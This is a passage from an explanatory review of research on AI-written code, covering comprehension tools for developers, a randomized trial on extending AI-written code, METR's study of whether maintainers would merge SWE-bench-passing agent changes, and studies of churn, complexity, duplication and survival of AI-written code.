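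Judging the possible damage also takes some knowledge of the system. One practitioner lists authentication, data deletion, database migrations and payments as areas that need especially strong human ownership, but the developer at the ticket company could easily have dismissed a rounding rule as trivial.

The harder problem is that developers decide whether code is worth studying one change at a time. A hundred changes can each be too minor to study and together produce a system that nobody understands. As a partial answer, some of van Heesch's participants suggested building systems from well-contained components whose behaviour people can measure from outside. An architect could then leave the inside of a component to AI, but somebody would still have to know how the components fit together.

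### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Some developers already slow themselves down. Seven of Oertel's participants ask for code in smaller pieces, and six spend extra time studying the code they get. Another seven avoid AI for hobby projects or when they want to learn something.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested whether a tool can make novices engage with code before they use it. They designed seven techniques and compared them with a baseline that showed the code and a full explanation. One technique had learners put scrambled lines in order, and another had them find errors the AI had inserted on purpose. In "Trace-and-Predict", learners followed the program line by line and predicted the values of its variables. In "Lead-and-Reveal", the AI asked what should happen at each step and showed the matching line only after the learner answered.

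In the first experiment, with 82 students, Lead-and-Reveal and Trace-and-Predict offered the best balance between learning and friction. In the second, 42 students judged how well they could write similar code without AI more accurately with Lead-and-Reveal than with Trace-and-Predict or the plain version, and Lead-and-Reveal did not increase their mental load. Having to think of the next step therefore helped students judge their own ability more than a ready-made explanation did.

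The technique suits exercises, where the purpose is to learn, but a developer who has asked an agent to change five files is unlikely to want to see the changes one line at a time. Even milder demands can be unpopular. Kazemitabaar and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca's group in which people relied less on bad AI advice when a tool made them think about it first, but liked that tool less.

Chou and colleagues added a map of the project to a coding agent's interface without changing the agent's speed. The map divides the project into about eight parts, named after what they do, with arrows showing how they work together. Parts blink while the agent is editing them and stay highlighted afterwards. The researchers randomly assigned eight developers to this interface and eight to the same agent with chat only.

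The map made almost no difference to how well people understood the new features overall, with a median score of 6 for map users and 5.5 for chat users, but it may have changed what they understood. Each group earned 44 points, of which 37 were for relationships between components among map users, compared with 27 among chat users. The chat users earned more points for knowing exactly where code was, which matters less because developers can usually find code by searching.

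Chat users also slowed down as the project grew, taking a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while map users kept about the same pace. This is the study's strongest result, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and it was one of many they examined. With only 16 participants, the difference in what people understood could easily be due to chance. A language model scored all the answers, and no one checked its scores.

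The agent's edits produced 19 map updates. After ten of them, the developer made the next request without opening or searching for any affected part of the map, though some may have looked at the code instead. Map users also wanted information it did not show, including the agent's reasoning and the exact lines it had changed.

Practitioners in Tavantzis's collection recommend stricter measures, which still need testing in real projects. One is a "comprehension gate", for example an agent that quizzes the developer about generated code and blocks the commit until she can explain it. Storey has built a prototype for guided tours that connect users' needs and design decisions to the code and tests. AI suggests stops on the tour and looks for outdated ones, while people decide what matters and write the tour's story.

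Gates could also backfire if managers used the results to judge individuals. Tavantzis and colleagues advise measuring comprehension only for whole teams, because developers who expect a bad score to count against them have a reason to hide what they don't understand.

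## Is AI-written code harder for other people to change?

Professional developers took about as long to extend code that others had written with AI as to extend code written by hand, and the finished code was of about the same quality. Borg and colleagues found this in what they describe as the first randomised trial on the question. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference, and it took place in late 2024, before agents were common. Unedited agent code has since done much worse with open-source maintainers, who would have refused to merge a large share of the changes that passed the tests.

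### A recipe application changes hands

The researchers published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. They recruited volunteers through social media and their own contacts. The volunteers worked remotely on RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines, and 151 of them submitted a working solution. Of those 151, 95% were professional developers.

In the first phase, participants added a time-related feature to the recipe search. Those who preferred working with AI could use any assistant, and most chose GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor. The others worked without one. Participants wrote 39 solutions with AI and 37 by hand, and the median completion time was 31% shorter with AI.

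In the second phase, the researchers randomly gave each of 75 new developers one of these solutions to extend so that the search also handled cost. They did not let these developers use AI.

| Second-phase result | Starting from code written with AI (40 people) | Starting from code written by hand (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 min | 173 min |
| Mean CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
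| Median share of lines that the tests run | 70% | 70% |
| Mean rating of own productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Individual times varied so much that the 37-minute gap in median times means little. If you picked one developer at random from each group, the one who had started from AI-written code would have been faster about 54% of the time.

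### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The difference was not statistically significant, which means chance could easily have produced it, but one kind of code may still be harder to change than the other. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-written code, so a slowdown of about a fifth would still fit the data.

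Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 developers in the second phase, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75 developers, they had about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. They interpret their result only as evidence against a large effect.

They also ran a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumption about the likely effect and updates it with the data. Starting from a neutral assumption, they estimated that code written with AI by a habitual AI user took 12.6% less time to extend than code written without AI, with a 95% interval from 46% less to 33% more. If it took 33% more, the extra time on a single later change of similar size would roughly cancel the time the first developer had saved.

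The neutral analysis gave a 76% probability that the habitual users' AI-written code was faster to extend. When the researchers started from a pessimistic assumption instead, the probability fell below 40%. The starting assumption would have mattered much less with strong data, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the true effect is a small speedup or a small slowdown.

The same model estimated that code by advanced Java developers took 28% less time to extend than code by beginners, but that interval also included zero. This suggests that the time measure was insensitive, since few people would conclude that a programmer's skill makes no difference to whoever inherits the code. The null result for AI is therefore not good evidence that using AI makes no difference.

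Much of the variation came from sources other than the inherited code. Almost half of the participants were interrupted while working, and many of them later estimated their time to the nearest half hour. Some were new to the Java tools or struggled to set them up. The instructions also let participants decide how much to clean up. One person guessed that the code changes had taken less than five minutes, while another spent about 13 hours, not counting the time spent studying the technology first.

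The researchers randomly assigned second-phase developers to solutions, but first-phase developers chose whether to use AI, and the AI group included more Java beginners. A difference between the two kinds of code could therefore come from the tool or from the people who chose it. The Bayesian analysis adjusts for Java skill and habitual AI use, but cannot adjust for everything else that distinguishes people who like these tools.

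Two-thirds of the people assigned to the second phase never submitted a valid solution. If they quit because the code was hard to change, the results would make that code look easier to change than it was. But the researchers invited about three people for each first-phase solution, so roughly a third must have finished in each group, and the dropouts probably didn't distort the comparison much.

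### The quality of the extended code

The only result in favour of AI concerns CodeHealth, a score that deducts points for constructions worth cleaning up. In the Bayesian analysis, code that habitual AI users had written with AI still scored 0.10 points higher after someone else had extended it by hand (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19), and this estimate barely depended on the starting assumption. For comparison, code first written by an advanced Java developer scored 0.16 points higher than code first written by a beginner.

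A tenth of a point is more than it sounds, because the score averages about 50 files and participants had no reason to touch most of them. But the average is weighted by file size, so a developer can raise it just by adding clean code. For example, adding 1,000 lines that score a perfect 10 to 2,500 lines that score 8.3 would raise the average to about 8.8, even though the old code would be as awkward as before and the next developer would have more to read.

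In one such case from the experiment, a Java beginner who used the AI tools as heavily as possible added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large styling library. The resulting code had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase, but the developer who inherited it took five and a half hours, more than twice the group's median. A high score can therefore coincide with a slow handover. The volume of code may not have caused the delay, though, because the second developer was unusually ambitious and also achieved the highest test coverage of the second phase.

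The detailed results are more mixed than the average. Of the 40 developers who inherited AI-written code, 22 made an already complex method more complex, compared with 11 of the 35 who inherited hand-written code. They often added another branch to a method that already had several. Seven of the 40 created an overlong condition, typically by adding a cost check to the existing ones, compared with one of the 35.

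On the other hand, people who inherited AI-written code removed complex methods more often (20% against 9%). They also passed bare numbers and text between methods less often in places where a purpose-built type would be clearer. Borg and colleagues compared many features of the code, so some differences of this size would turn up by chance.

### How far the result reaches

Some of the code in the AI group was written by hand. Of the group's 39 solutions, 12 came from people who said they had used the assistant only "sometimes", and two participants used AI only to navigate the existing code and wrote all the new code themselves. The hand-written code would make any effect of AI, good or bad, harder to detect.

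No participant in the first phase handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, though a few came close. One reported feeling "more like a product manager than a programmer". Most of the others were professionals adding a modest feature to a small application. They could have understood the code they submitted if they wanted to, but nobody tested whether they understood it.

Even if they hadn't, the experiment would probably not have detected the harm, because the second developer had no contact with the first in either group. On a real team, the author of hand-written code can usually explain it to a colleague, at least for a while. Naur thought the author's understanding mattered more than the program text. A developer who accepted an agent's code unread has little understanding to pass on, so AI may make handovers harder even when the code is just as good. To measure this, researchers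 would have to let the second developer ask the first one questions.

The tasks were also small for a test of maintainability. Half of those who inherited AI-written code added fewer than 57 lines to it, and 14 second-phase participants called the task simplistic. Such a task can reveal a confusing method but is unlikely to show the effects of a year of uncoordinated changes. The researchers did not study security, or what happens when the second developer also uses AI, as most now would.

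The lead author works for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth metric, and three co-authors are consultants at a firm that offers AI-accelerated software delivery. The preregistration limits how far these commercial interests could have shaped the main analysis, and the researchers published their data and scripts. The result on completion time doesn't depend on CodeHealth, but the small advantage for AI relies on a version of that score that CodeScene had made more sensitive for small programs in an earlier project with another firm. The adjustment is sensible, but it is a reason to repeat the finding with an independent measure.

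### Would maintainers merge what agents write?

Borg's participants chose what to submit, but in many tests of coding agents no person makes that choice. The agent writes a change, which counts as a success if it passes automated tests. One widely used benchmark of this kind, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

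In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined whether the people who run these projects would accept such changes. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes by agents running on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (2025). The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI. METR asked them to review each change as they would in real life and either accept it or request revisions.

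The researchers mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged months or years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Evidently reviewers disagree or standards change over time, so a rejection does not prove that a change is unfit for the project.

The maintainers accepted only about a third to a half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests, depending on the model. METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness by treating the 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% acceptance would get 50%. Even on this scale, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Averaged over all the problems, including those the agents failed outright, success rates were 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when tests did.

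METR also used the scores to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes in 50% of attempts. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The exact figures are uncertain because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

### Why the maintainers said no

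Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for a rejection:

- The change did not solve the reported problem, or had bugs of its own.
- It solved the problem but broke other code.
- It worked, but the code was poor, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

Of the three reasons for refusing a change, only poor code bears directly on how hard other people will find it to work with. The other two mean that the tests missed a fault. A maintainer would have had two grounds for refusing the ticket company's refund code, since the agent's new rounding rule was wrong and duplicated one the project already had.

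Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes varied by model. They accepted hardly more changes from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of the rejected changes passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote considerably poorer code than the Anthropic models, so a model's position on the benchmark doesn't reliably predict how maintainers will judge its code.

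It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance is growing. The acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. Among only the leading models of each period, the difference was about 4 points a year, which could easily be due to chance.

### How harsh was the comparison?

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while human contributors can usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. The finding therefore concerns code that has not been revised after review. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code.

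The maintainers might also have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects. But METR made the agents' work easier to accept by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a common reason for rejection, and by removing leftover debugging files.

The human baseline is also imprecise. It rests on only 47 changes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be 13 points higher or lower than 68%, and the published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. A lower baseline would narrow the gap. The gap was much wider for pytest (43 points) than for scikit-learn (18 points). A single maintainer judged all the pytest changes, so the wider gap could reflect that person's standards as much as the code.

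METR checked whether the tests had wrongly failed changes that a maintainer would have accepted. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 of the reported problems, and accepted a failed change for only one of the 27.

These findings are compatible with Borg's null result. In Borg's experiment, a developer could discard or rewrite whatever looked wrong in the model's code before the next person worked on it. The maintainers saw agents' code that no developer had revised. They were also predicting trouble, whereas Borg's second-phase developers had to change the code themselves. Nobody has yet merged the changes that maintainers rejected for poor quality and timed other people working on them, so it's unknown how much those flaws would have slowed them down.

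### The experiment that is still missing

No experiment from 2026 appears to have had new developers take over agent-written code and change it. In the closest one, by Balepur and colleagues, students extended web pages they had built with an agent. They did about as well as students who had written most of their code themselves, but every student was working on their own project.

The students' remarks suggest what someone new to such code might find. Several said the agent's code comments, well-named functions or modular structure had made their page easier to extend. One of them said the comments showed where new features belonged, but that the code as a whole was much harder to understand because the student had not fully reviewed it. Another student had more code to understand because the agent had added styling that the task did not call for.

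Comments may therefore help people find the right place for a change without helping them understand the program. Among the 27 agent users, those whose main file was longer or contained a larger share of comments scored lower on comprehension. This is only a correlation, and weaker students may have accepted more of the agent's output. But it's a reason not to assume that heavily commented code is easy to take over. In Borg's first phase, 79% of AI users added comments, compared with 54% of the others.

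Indirect evidence about agents is less encouraging than Borg's result. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that complexity and static-analysis warnings rise in projects that adopt agents. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found that agents do worse when they build on agent-written code than on human code. Neither result shows how well people can change agent-written code. To find out, researchers would have to repeat Borg's second phase with code from current agents, an application too large to read in an afternoon, and considerably more than 75 developers.

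## What happens to duplication, complexity and churn when projects adopt AI tools?

Projects that adopt AI tools produce much more code for a month or two. Their complexity and static-analysis warnings probably rise too, though most of that increase seems to come from the larger amount of code. Studies of duplication contradict one another. Churn has gone up since AI tools arrived, but nobody has shown that the tools caused it.

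### GitClear's trend lines

The best-known figures on churn come from GitClear, a firm that sells code analytics. Its software sorts the changed lines in version histories by what the developer did. A line counts as moved if it is removed from one place and added in another within the same commit (a saved set of changes). It counts as copied if the same line appears in several files or functions at once. GitClear measures churn over a two-week window.

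In *Coding on Copilot* (2024), William Harding and Matthew Kloster of GitClear analysed 153 million changed lines. Churn rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 5.5% in 2023, and they projected 7.1% for 2024. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million lines. Copied lines rose from 8.3% of changed lines in 2021 to 12.3% in 2024, while moved lines fell from about 25% to under 10%.

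GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of refactoring, because a developer who turns existing code into a shared function has to move it. But it reports moved lines as a share of all changed lines, so adding more new code lowers that share even if developers refactor as much as before. Suppose a team changes 100 lines, 25 of which are moved. If it still moves 25 lines but triples its other changes from 75 to 225, the moved share drops from 25% to 10%.

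The copying measure also misses some duplication. It would not count the ticket company's second rounding rule, because the new lines differ from the old ones.

The larger problem is that a trend over calendar years has no comparison group. Many software companies hired quickly and then laid people off in the same period, and the mix of projects in GitClear's data can change from year to year. The first two reports did not identify which lines a model had written, so they cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that happened after 2020.

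In January 2026 GitClear compared heavy users of AI tools with light users. This controls for anything that affects all developers in the same year, but developers choose how much AI to use, and heavy users may differ in experience or in the kind of project they work on. The firm's 2026 report covers 623 million changes, which makes the trend more precise but its cause no clearer. GitClear also has a commercial interest in the subject, since managers who worry about churn are potential customers.

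### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, did have a comparison group. They searched GitHub for the configuration files in which developers give instructions to Cursor, and dated each project's adoption of the tool from its first such file. They found 806 projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. By then Cursor could edit several files at once, and from February 2025 it worked as an agent by default. The median project had three contributors.

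To find comparable projects, the researchers estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor in a given month. The estimate used the project's age and its recent history, including stars, pull requests, releases and active users in each of the previous six months. They then matched each adopter with three projects that never adopted Cursor but had a similar likelihood of doing so and the same main programming language. Some adopters shared a match, so there were 1,380 controls in total.

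The adopters and controls were only roughly matched, with adopters averaging about four times as much recorded activity before adoption. Difference-in-differences can handle a constant gap like this, but it requires parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same proportion without Cursor. If the adopters were about to grow faster anyway, the method would wrongly attribute the extra growth to Cursor.

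Nobody can observe what would have happened without Cursor. He and colleagues therefore checked whether the groups were already drifting apart between six and two months before adoption, and found no significant drift in any of their five measures. This makes it more plausible that the groups would have followed parallel trends without Cursor, but it can't rule out the effect of something else that changed at the moment of adoption. For example, if a team installed Cursor because it was starting a large new feature, the check would not detect this, and the feature would still distort the result.

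In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they would have otherwise. This increase disappeared after two months. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, they added 29% more lines, while the number of commits did not change significantly.

Static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 42%, and both stayed high. The paper's discussion section gives the rise in complexity as 25%, which does not match its results table. Both measures come from SonarQube, an analysis program whose complexity score is meant to reflect how hard code is to understand.

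Duplication showed no statistically significant rise. The share of duplicated lines rose 7% in relative terms, for example from 10% of the code to 10.7%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 2% fall to a 17% rise. The researchers saw hints of a modest increase among the heaviest users.

All these effects are relative to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, which already included Copilot and ChatGPT. At least some control projects probably used AI, and 382 of the adopters had files suggesting that they used other AI coding tools. The increases in warnings and complexity were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor was the cause.

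### More code or worse code?

The warnings and the complexity score are totals for a whole project, so a project that grows by 30% with code exactly like its old code will have about 30% more of both. The main analysis controls for project size, and He and colleagues also built a second model to track how size, speed and quality affect one another from month to month.

This model predicts a project's warnings in a given month from its warnings the month before, its size, the lines it added and whether it had adopted Cursor. Messy code may slow a team down, but hurrying may also make a team's code messier, so the researchers used values from two and three months earlier in place of the current number of lines added. This works if whatever disturbed the project in the current month could not have affected those earlier values.

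In the second model, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings. Complexity was still 9% higher than in projects of similar size and speed that did not use Cursor, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 16%. Size explained most of the rest, since a project with 10% more code had about 8% more warnings and complexity.

The two models estimate slightly different things, so we can't attribute the difference between 42 and 9 to size. Still, He and colleagues conclude that Cursor users may add no more warnings than other teams that write code at the same pace. This helps maintainers little, because a developer looking for the fault in a refund has to search all the code, even if each line is as clean as it was a year ago.

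The new warnings were mostly about style and tidiness. In a sample of 195,010 warnings from the adopters, new warnings about naming rose from 12 to 33 per project per month, those about logic errors from 7.6 to 9.7, and those about security from 1.8 to 3.8. Warnings about outdated or deprecated functions fell from 17.8 to 13.4, perhaps because the models were trained on recent code. The sample has no control group, so it can't show that Cursor caused these changes.

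### The result depends on the statistical method

He et al. calculated the difference-in-differences in three ways that economists use when projects adopt a tool at different times, and put two of them in an appendix. The main method uses every month before adoption, together with all the controls, to predict how each adopter would have developed without Cursor. The appendix uses two-way fixed effects, an older method that can give wrong estimates when the effect changes over time, and a cohort method, which compares the projects that adopted in each month with projects that had not yet adopted, then averages the results.

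| Change after adopting Cursor | Main method | Two-way fixed effects | Cohort method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% | +83% | +54% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | −10% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +42% | +26% | −4% (not significant) |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not significant) | +2% (not significant) | 0% (not significant) |

All three methods show that projects added more lines and that duplication did not change significantly. They give conflicting results for warnings and complexity, the findings the paper is known for.

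He and colleagues suggest that the cohort method lacked the statistical power to detect the effect, because many of the monthly groups contained fewer than 100 projects. Low power can't be the whole explanation, because the method's margins of error put the largest plausible rise at about 15% for warnings and 20% for complexity, well below the main estimates. The results may also differ because the cohort method adjusts only for what projects looked like before adoption, while the others also adjust for changes afterwards. The researchers say that econometric theory doesn't settle which approach is better here, and they advise caution about the quality results. A moderate rise in complexity seems more likely than none, but 42% is the highest of three estimates.

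### Why the extra speed faded

One explanation is that the projects slowed themselves down by accumulating technical debt. In the second model, a project whose complexity doubles adds about 39% fewer lines the following month, and one whose warnings double adds about 33% fewer. (The paper gives 64.5% and 50.3%, apparently because it calculates the change in the opposite direction.)

However, complexity rose by 42% in the average project that adopted Cursor, which by the same calculation would reduce lines added by only about 22%. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the whole gain from Cursor. He and colleagues therefore think many developers probably tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. In months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration, the projects kept adding more lines than expected. The pattern would also fit teams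 that adopted Cursor for one burst of work and then finished it.

Lines added are a poor measure of speed, because a developer can improve a project by replacing two rounding rules with one shared function while adding almost no lines.

### Issues in AI commits, and how many remain

The Cursor study follows whole projects and doesn't show which warnings came from AI-written code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) instead examined individual commits. They collected 302,579 from 6,299 GitHub projects, each with GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin named in the version history as an author or co-author of the commit. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, and attributed a new issue to the commit only if it was on a line the commit had changed.

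The commits introduced 484,366 new issues. All of these came from 9% of the commits, which introduced an average of 17 or 18 each. About 89% of the issues were code smells, such as an instruction that catches every kind of error and so hides important ones. Another 6% could make a program fail, and 5% were potentially insecure patterns.

Most of the issues that could make a program fail were references to something that did not exist. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, Devin added a call that passed an undefined variable called "cache", so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed the bug 42 days later.

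The share of commits with at least one issue ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Liu and colleagues caution against reading this as a ranking, because developers may use the tools for different kinds of work.

AI commits also fixed about as many code smells (439,817) as they introduced (432,748). The counting rule slightly favours the tools, because a new issue counted only if it was on a changed line, while an old issue that disappeared counted as fixed wherever it had been. AI commits introduced more correctness issues than they fixed, and about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed.

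Liu and colleagues then checked the latest version of each project and found that 22.7% of the issues they could track were still there. The share was similar for new and old issues, at 21.3% for those less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. Perhaps developers fix most issues soon or not at all, though the older commits may differ from the recent ones in other ways.

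The study counts an issue as gone if it is missing from the latest code, even if nobody fixed it on purpose. Somebody may have deleted or rewritten the file. The issue may also have been on a side branch that never reached the main version, because the researchers collected commits from every branch. When two of the researchers checked a sample of the automatic results by hand, about one in seven reported issues was not real, and the tracking was wrong about as often.

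The number of surviving issues had passed 100,000 by February 2026, and Liu and colleagues present this as growing debt. Some growth was inevitable because almost half of the commits were less than three months old at the time of analysis.

The study's main limitation is that it has no human baseline, so it can't show whether 22.7% is high. Liu and colleagues left one out because developers often use AI without recording it, which means an unlabelled commit may not be human-written. They cite earlier research showing that code smells in human-written code can also last a long time.

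### AI-written files next to human-written files

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared AI-written code with human code in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub for files with comments crediting an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and removed false matches with a set of rules and a language model. In spot checks, 85% to 88% of the files they had classified as AI-written really were. For each of the 19,816 files classified as AI-written, they randomly picked two human-written files from the same project, in the same language and of similar length where possible.

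| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Lines per file | 257 | 193 |
| Statements per function | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Branching score per function (cyclomatic complexity) | 2.62 | 2.47 |
| Deepest nesting per function | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Duplicated lines | 18.7% | 25.9% |
| Analyser alerts per 1,000 lines | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| High-severity security alerts per 1,000 lines | 0.93 | 0.46 |

AI-written functions were longer and somewhat more deeply nested but hardly branched more. This fits the second Cursor model, in which most of the added complexity came with added code. Comments made up 18% of the lines in both groups, so documentation does not explain the extra length.

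Alerts were about 11% more frequent in AI-written code, but actual errors were equally common. The gap in high-severity security alerts depended heavily on the language. In JavaScript, AI-written files had 4.02 per 1,000 lines and human-written files had 1.14, while in TypeScript the rates were 0.08 and 0.79. Because these two closely related languages gave opposite results, the overall doubling of these alerts is weak evidence about AI-written code in general.

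The developers mostly credited ChatGPT, so the comparison concerns chat assistants more than agents. It also covers only developers who wrote in a comment that AI had helped them. They may be unusually careful, or they may have added the comment as a warning because they didn't trust the code.

### Why the duplication results conflict

GitClear found more copying, He and colleagues found no significant change, and Mao and colleagues found less duplication in AI-written files than in human-written ones. The three studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

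GitClear measures copying in the changes developers make each year, while SonarQube measures duplication in a project's whole codebase, most of which predates the AI tool. If 8.3% of a project's old code and 12.3% of its new code were duplicated, and new code made up a fifth of the total, the overall share would be 9.1%, a relative rise of about 10%. The Cursor study could not have distinguished a rise of that size from chance.

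The lower duplication figure for AI-written files comes almost entirely from code repeated across files, which was 17.2% for AI-written files and 24.5% for human-written ones. Duplication within single files was nearly equal. Mao and colleagues interpret the human figure as a sign of systematic reuse through templates and shared utilities. But calling a shared function avoids duplication, so the human figure could equally reflect years of copying. The sample also contained almost twice as many human-written files, which gave each of them more potential matches if the detector searched only within the sample.

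These tools detect repeated text, so none of them would reliably find the ticket company's second rounding rule. A model that writes a new version of an existing function each time produces little identical code, but this may do more harm than copying, because a developer who corrects one version can't find the others by searching for the same lines. A drop in measured duplication is therefore weak evidence of better reuse.

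### Follow-up changes and unstable releases

Mao and colleagues also tracked edits after each commit. In the first week, they found no reliable difference in how many AI-written and human-written files developers edited again. After 90 days, developers had edited 2.0% of the AI-written files and 0.3% of the human-written ones, and had changed an average of 3.2 lines compared with 0.3. Most files in both groups were unchanged, so a small number of troublesome or very active files account for the difference. Reverts were extremely rare in both groups.

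The human-written files are a questionable baseline. They came from commits that changed 345 files on average, compared with 93 for the AI-written files. Commits that large often import finished code, which is unlikely to change much in the following weeks. The AI-written files may look unstable in this comparison partly because developers were still working on them. Tracing individual lines from the day of the merge better measures how soon developers rewrite AI-written code.

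DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys software professionals about a later stage, when changes reach users. Its measure of stability reflects how often releases fail and need repair. In the *Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (2024), DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in stability and a 1.5% fall in delivery speed. In *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), AI adoption was associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability.

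These are correlations between survey answers, and teams that adopt AI eagerly may take more risks in general. Google sells AI coding tools, so the finding on stability runs against its commercial interest. DORA suggested in 2024 that stability fell because AI makes it easy to write more code at once, and larger changes are more likely to fail when they go live. If that is right, teams could recover some of the lost stability by releasing AI-written code in smaller pieces.

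## Is AI-written code rewritten sooner than human code?

Developers do not appear to rewrite merged AI-written code sooner than human code, at least in the open-source projects researchers have followed. Lines written by GitHub Copilot's agent have tended to last longer than human lines. For the coding agent Devin, there is too little data to tell. The published studies contradict one another, largely because researchers count in different ways. Agents' lines may receive more bug fixes, but the evidence is fragile.

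### Following a line after the merge

Researchers who study code survival measure the time from when a project merges a line until a later commit changes or deletes it. They often follow lines for months.

Measuring how soon a line of code is rewritten is hard because the line can move. Suppose the agent's rounding rule is on line 40 of the ticket company's refund file. A developer adds ten lines at the top, which pushes the rule down to line 50. A program that checks only line 40 now finds different text and records a change that nobody made. If someone renames the file, every line in it seems to disappear. Better programs track each line through moves and renames.

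Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, read the later history of 299 lines to compare line-number tracking with a method that follows the line itself. Only about 36% of the changes found by line-number tracking were real, compared with about 99% for the other method, which missed about 7% of the real changes. On a much larger sample, line-number tracking gave 64.5% as the share of human-written lines that developers had changed, while following the line itself gave 29.0%.

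Researchers also have to decide which files to leave out. Projects often store copies of other people's libraries or generated files, and replacing such a file changes thousands of lines at once. In Rahman's data, 96% of the lines in such files came from human pull requests, mostly from a single file. Developers had changed 46.5% of human lines with these files included and 25.0% without them. The agents' figures stayed at 20% to 22% either way, so including these files would greatly exaggerate the durability of agent code relative to human code.

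### Survival curves and hazard ratios

A survival curve shows the share of lines still unchanged at each point after the merge. Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends, so researchers know only that these lines lasted at least until then.

Suppose a study follows ten lines of code, counting days from when each was merged. On day 10 a developer changes one line, and the survival curve falls to 90%. Four other lines were merged later, so the study ends when they reach day 60. On day 90 a developer changes one of the five lines still under observation. The other four survive, so the curve falls to four-fifths of 90%, or 72%. Counting the four late lines as permanent survivors would give 80%, which is too optimistic. Dropping them would give 67%, which ignores the 60 days they are known to have lasted.

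A hazard ratio compares how fast developers change two groups of lines. If in one week they change 10 of every 1,000 untouched human lines and 8 of every 1,000 untouched agent lines, the ratio is 8/10, or 0.8. A ratio below 1 means that agent lines last longer, and a ratio above 1 means that developers change them sooner. If the ratio stays constant, it also links the two survival curves:

share of agent lines surviving = (share of human lines surviving)^(hazard ratio)

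If 70% of human-written lines survive a year, a hazard ratio of 0.8 for agent-written lines relative to human-written ones implies that about 75% of agent-written lines survive, and a ratio of 1.5 implies that about 59% do.

The ratio changes over time. Thirty days after the merge, 90.4% of the human lines in Rahman's data were unchanged, compared with 88% to 89% of the agents' lines. The order reversed after about 45 to 60 days, and for most of the following months a larger share of the agents' lines was unchanged. A three-week study can therefore give the opposite result from a six-month study of the same code.

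### The conflicting results

Popescu and colleagues found that human code lasts longer than code written by AI agents. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), their results suggest that projects keep agents' code less often and change it more. Rahman and colleagues report that Popescu's group checked whether all the lines in a commit were still unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits stayed unchanged more often than those of all five agents, but the differences were small.

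*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) also suggests that AI-written code is rewritten sooner. It compares 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people and tracks symbols, the names of functions and other elements in code. Churn was 7.33% for agents' symbols and 4.10% for human ones. The median time before developers removed a symbol was 3 days for agents' symbols and 34 days for human ones. Because churn was so low, these medians presumably cover only the few symbols that developers removed.

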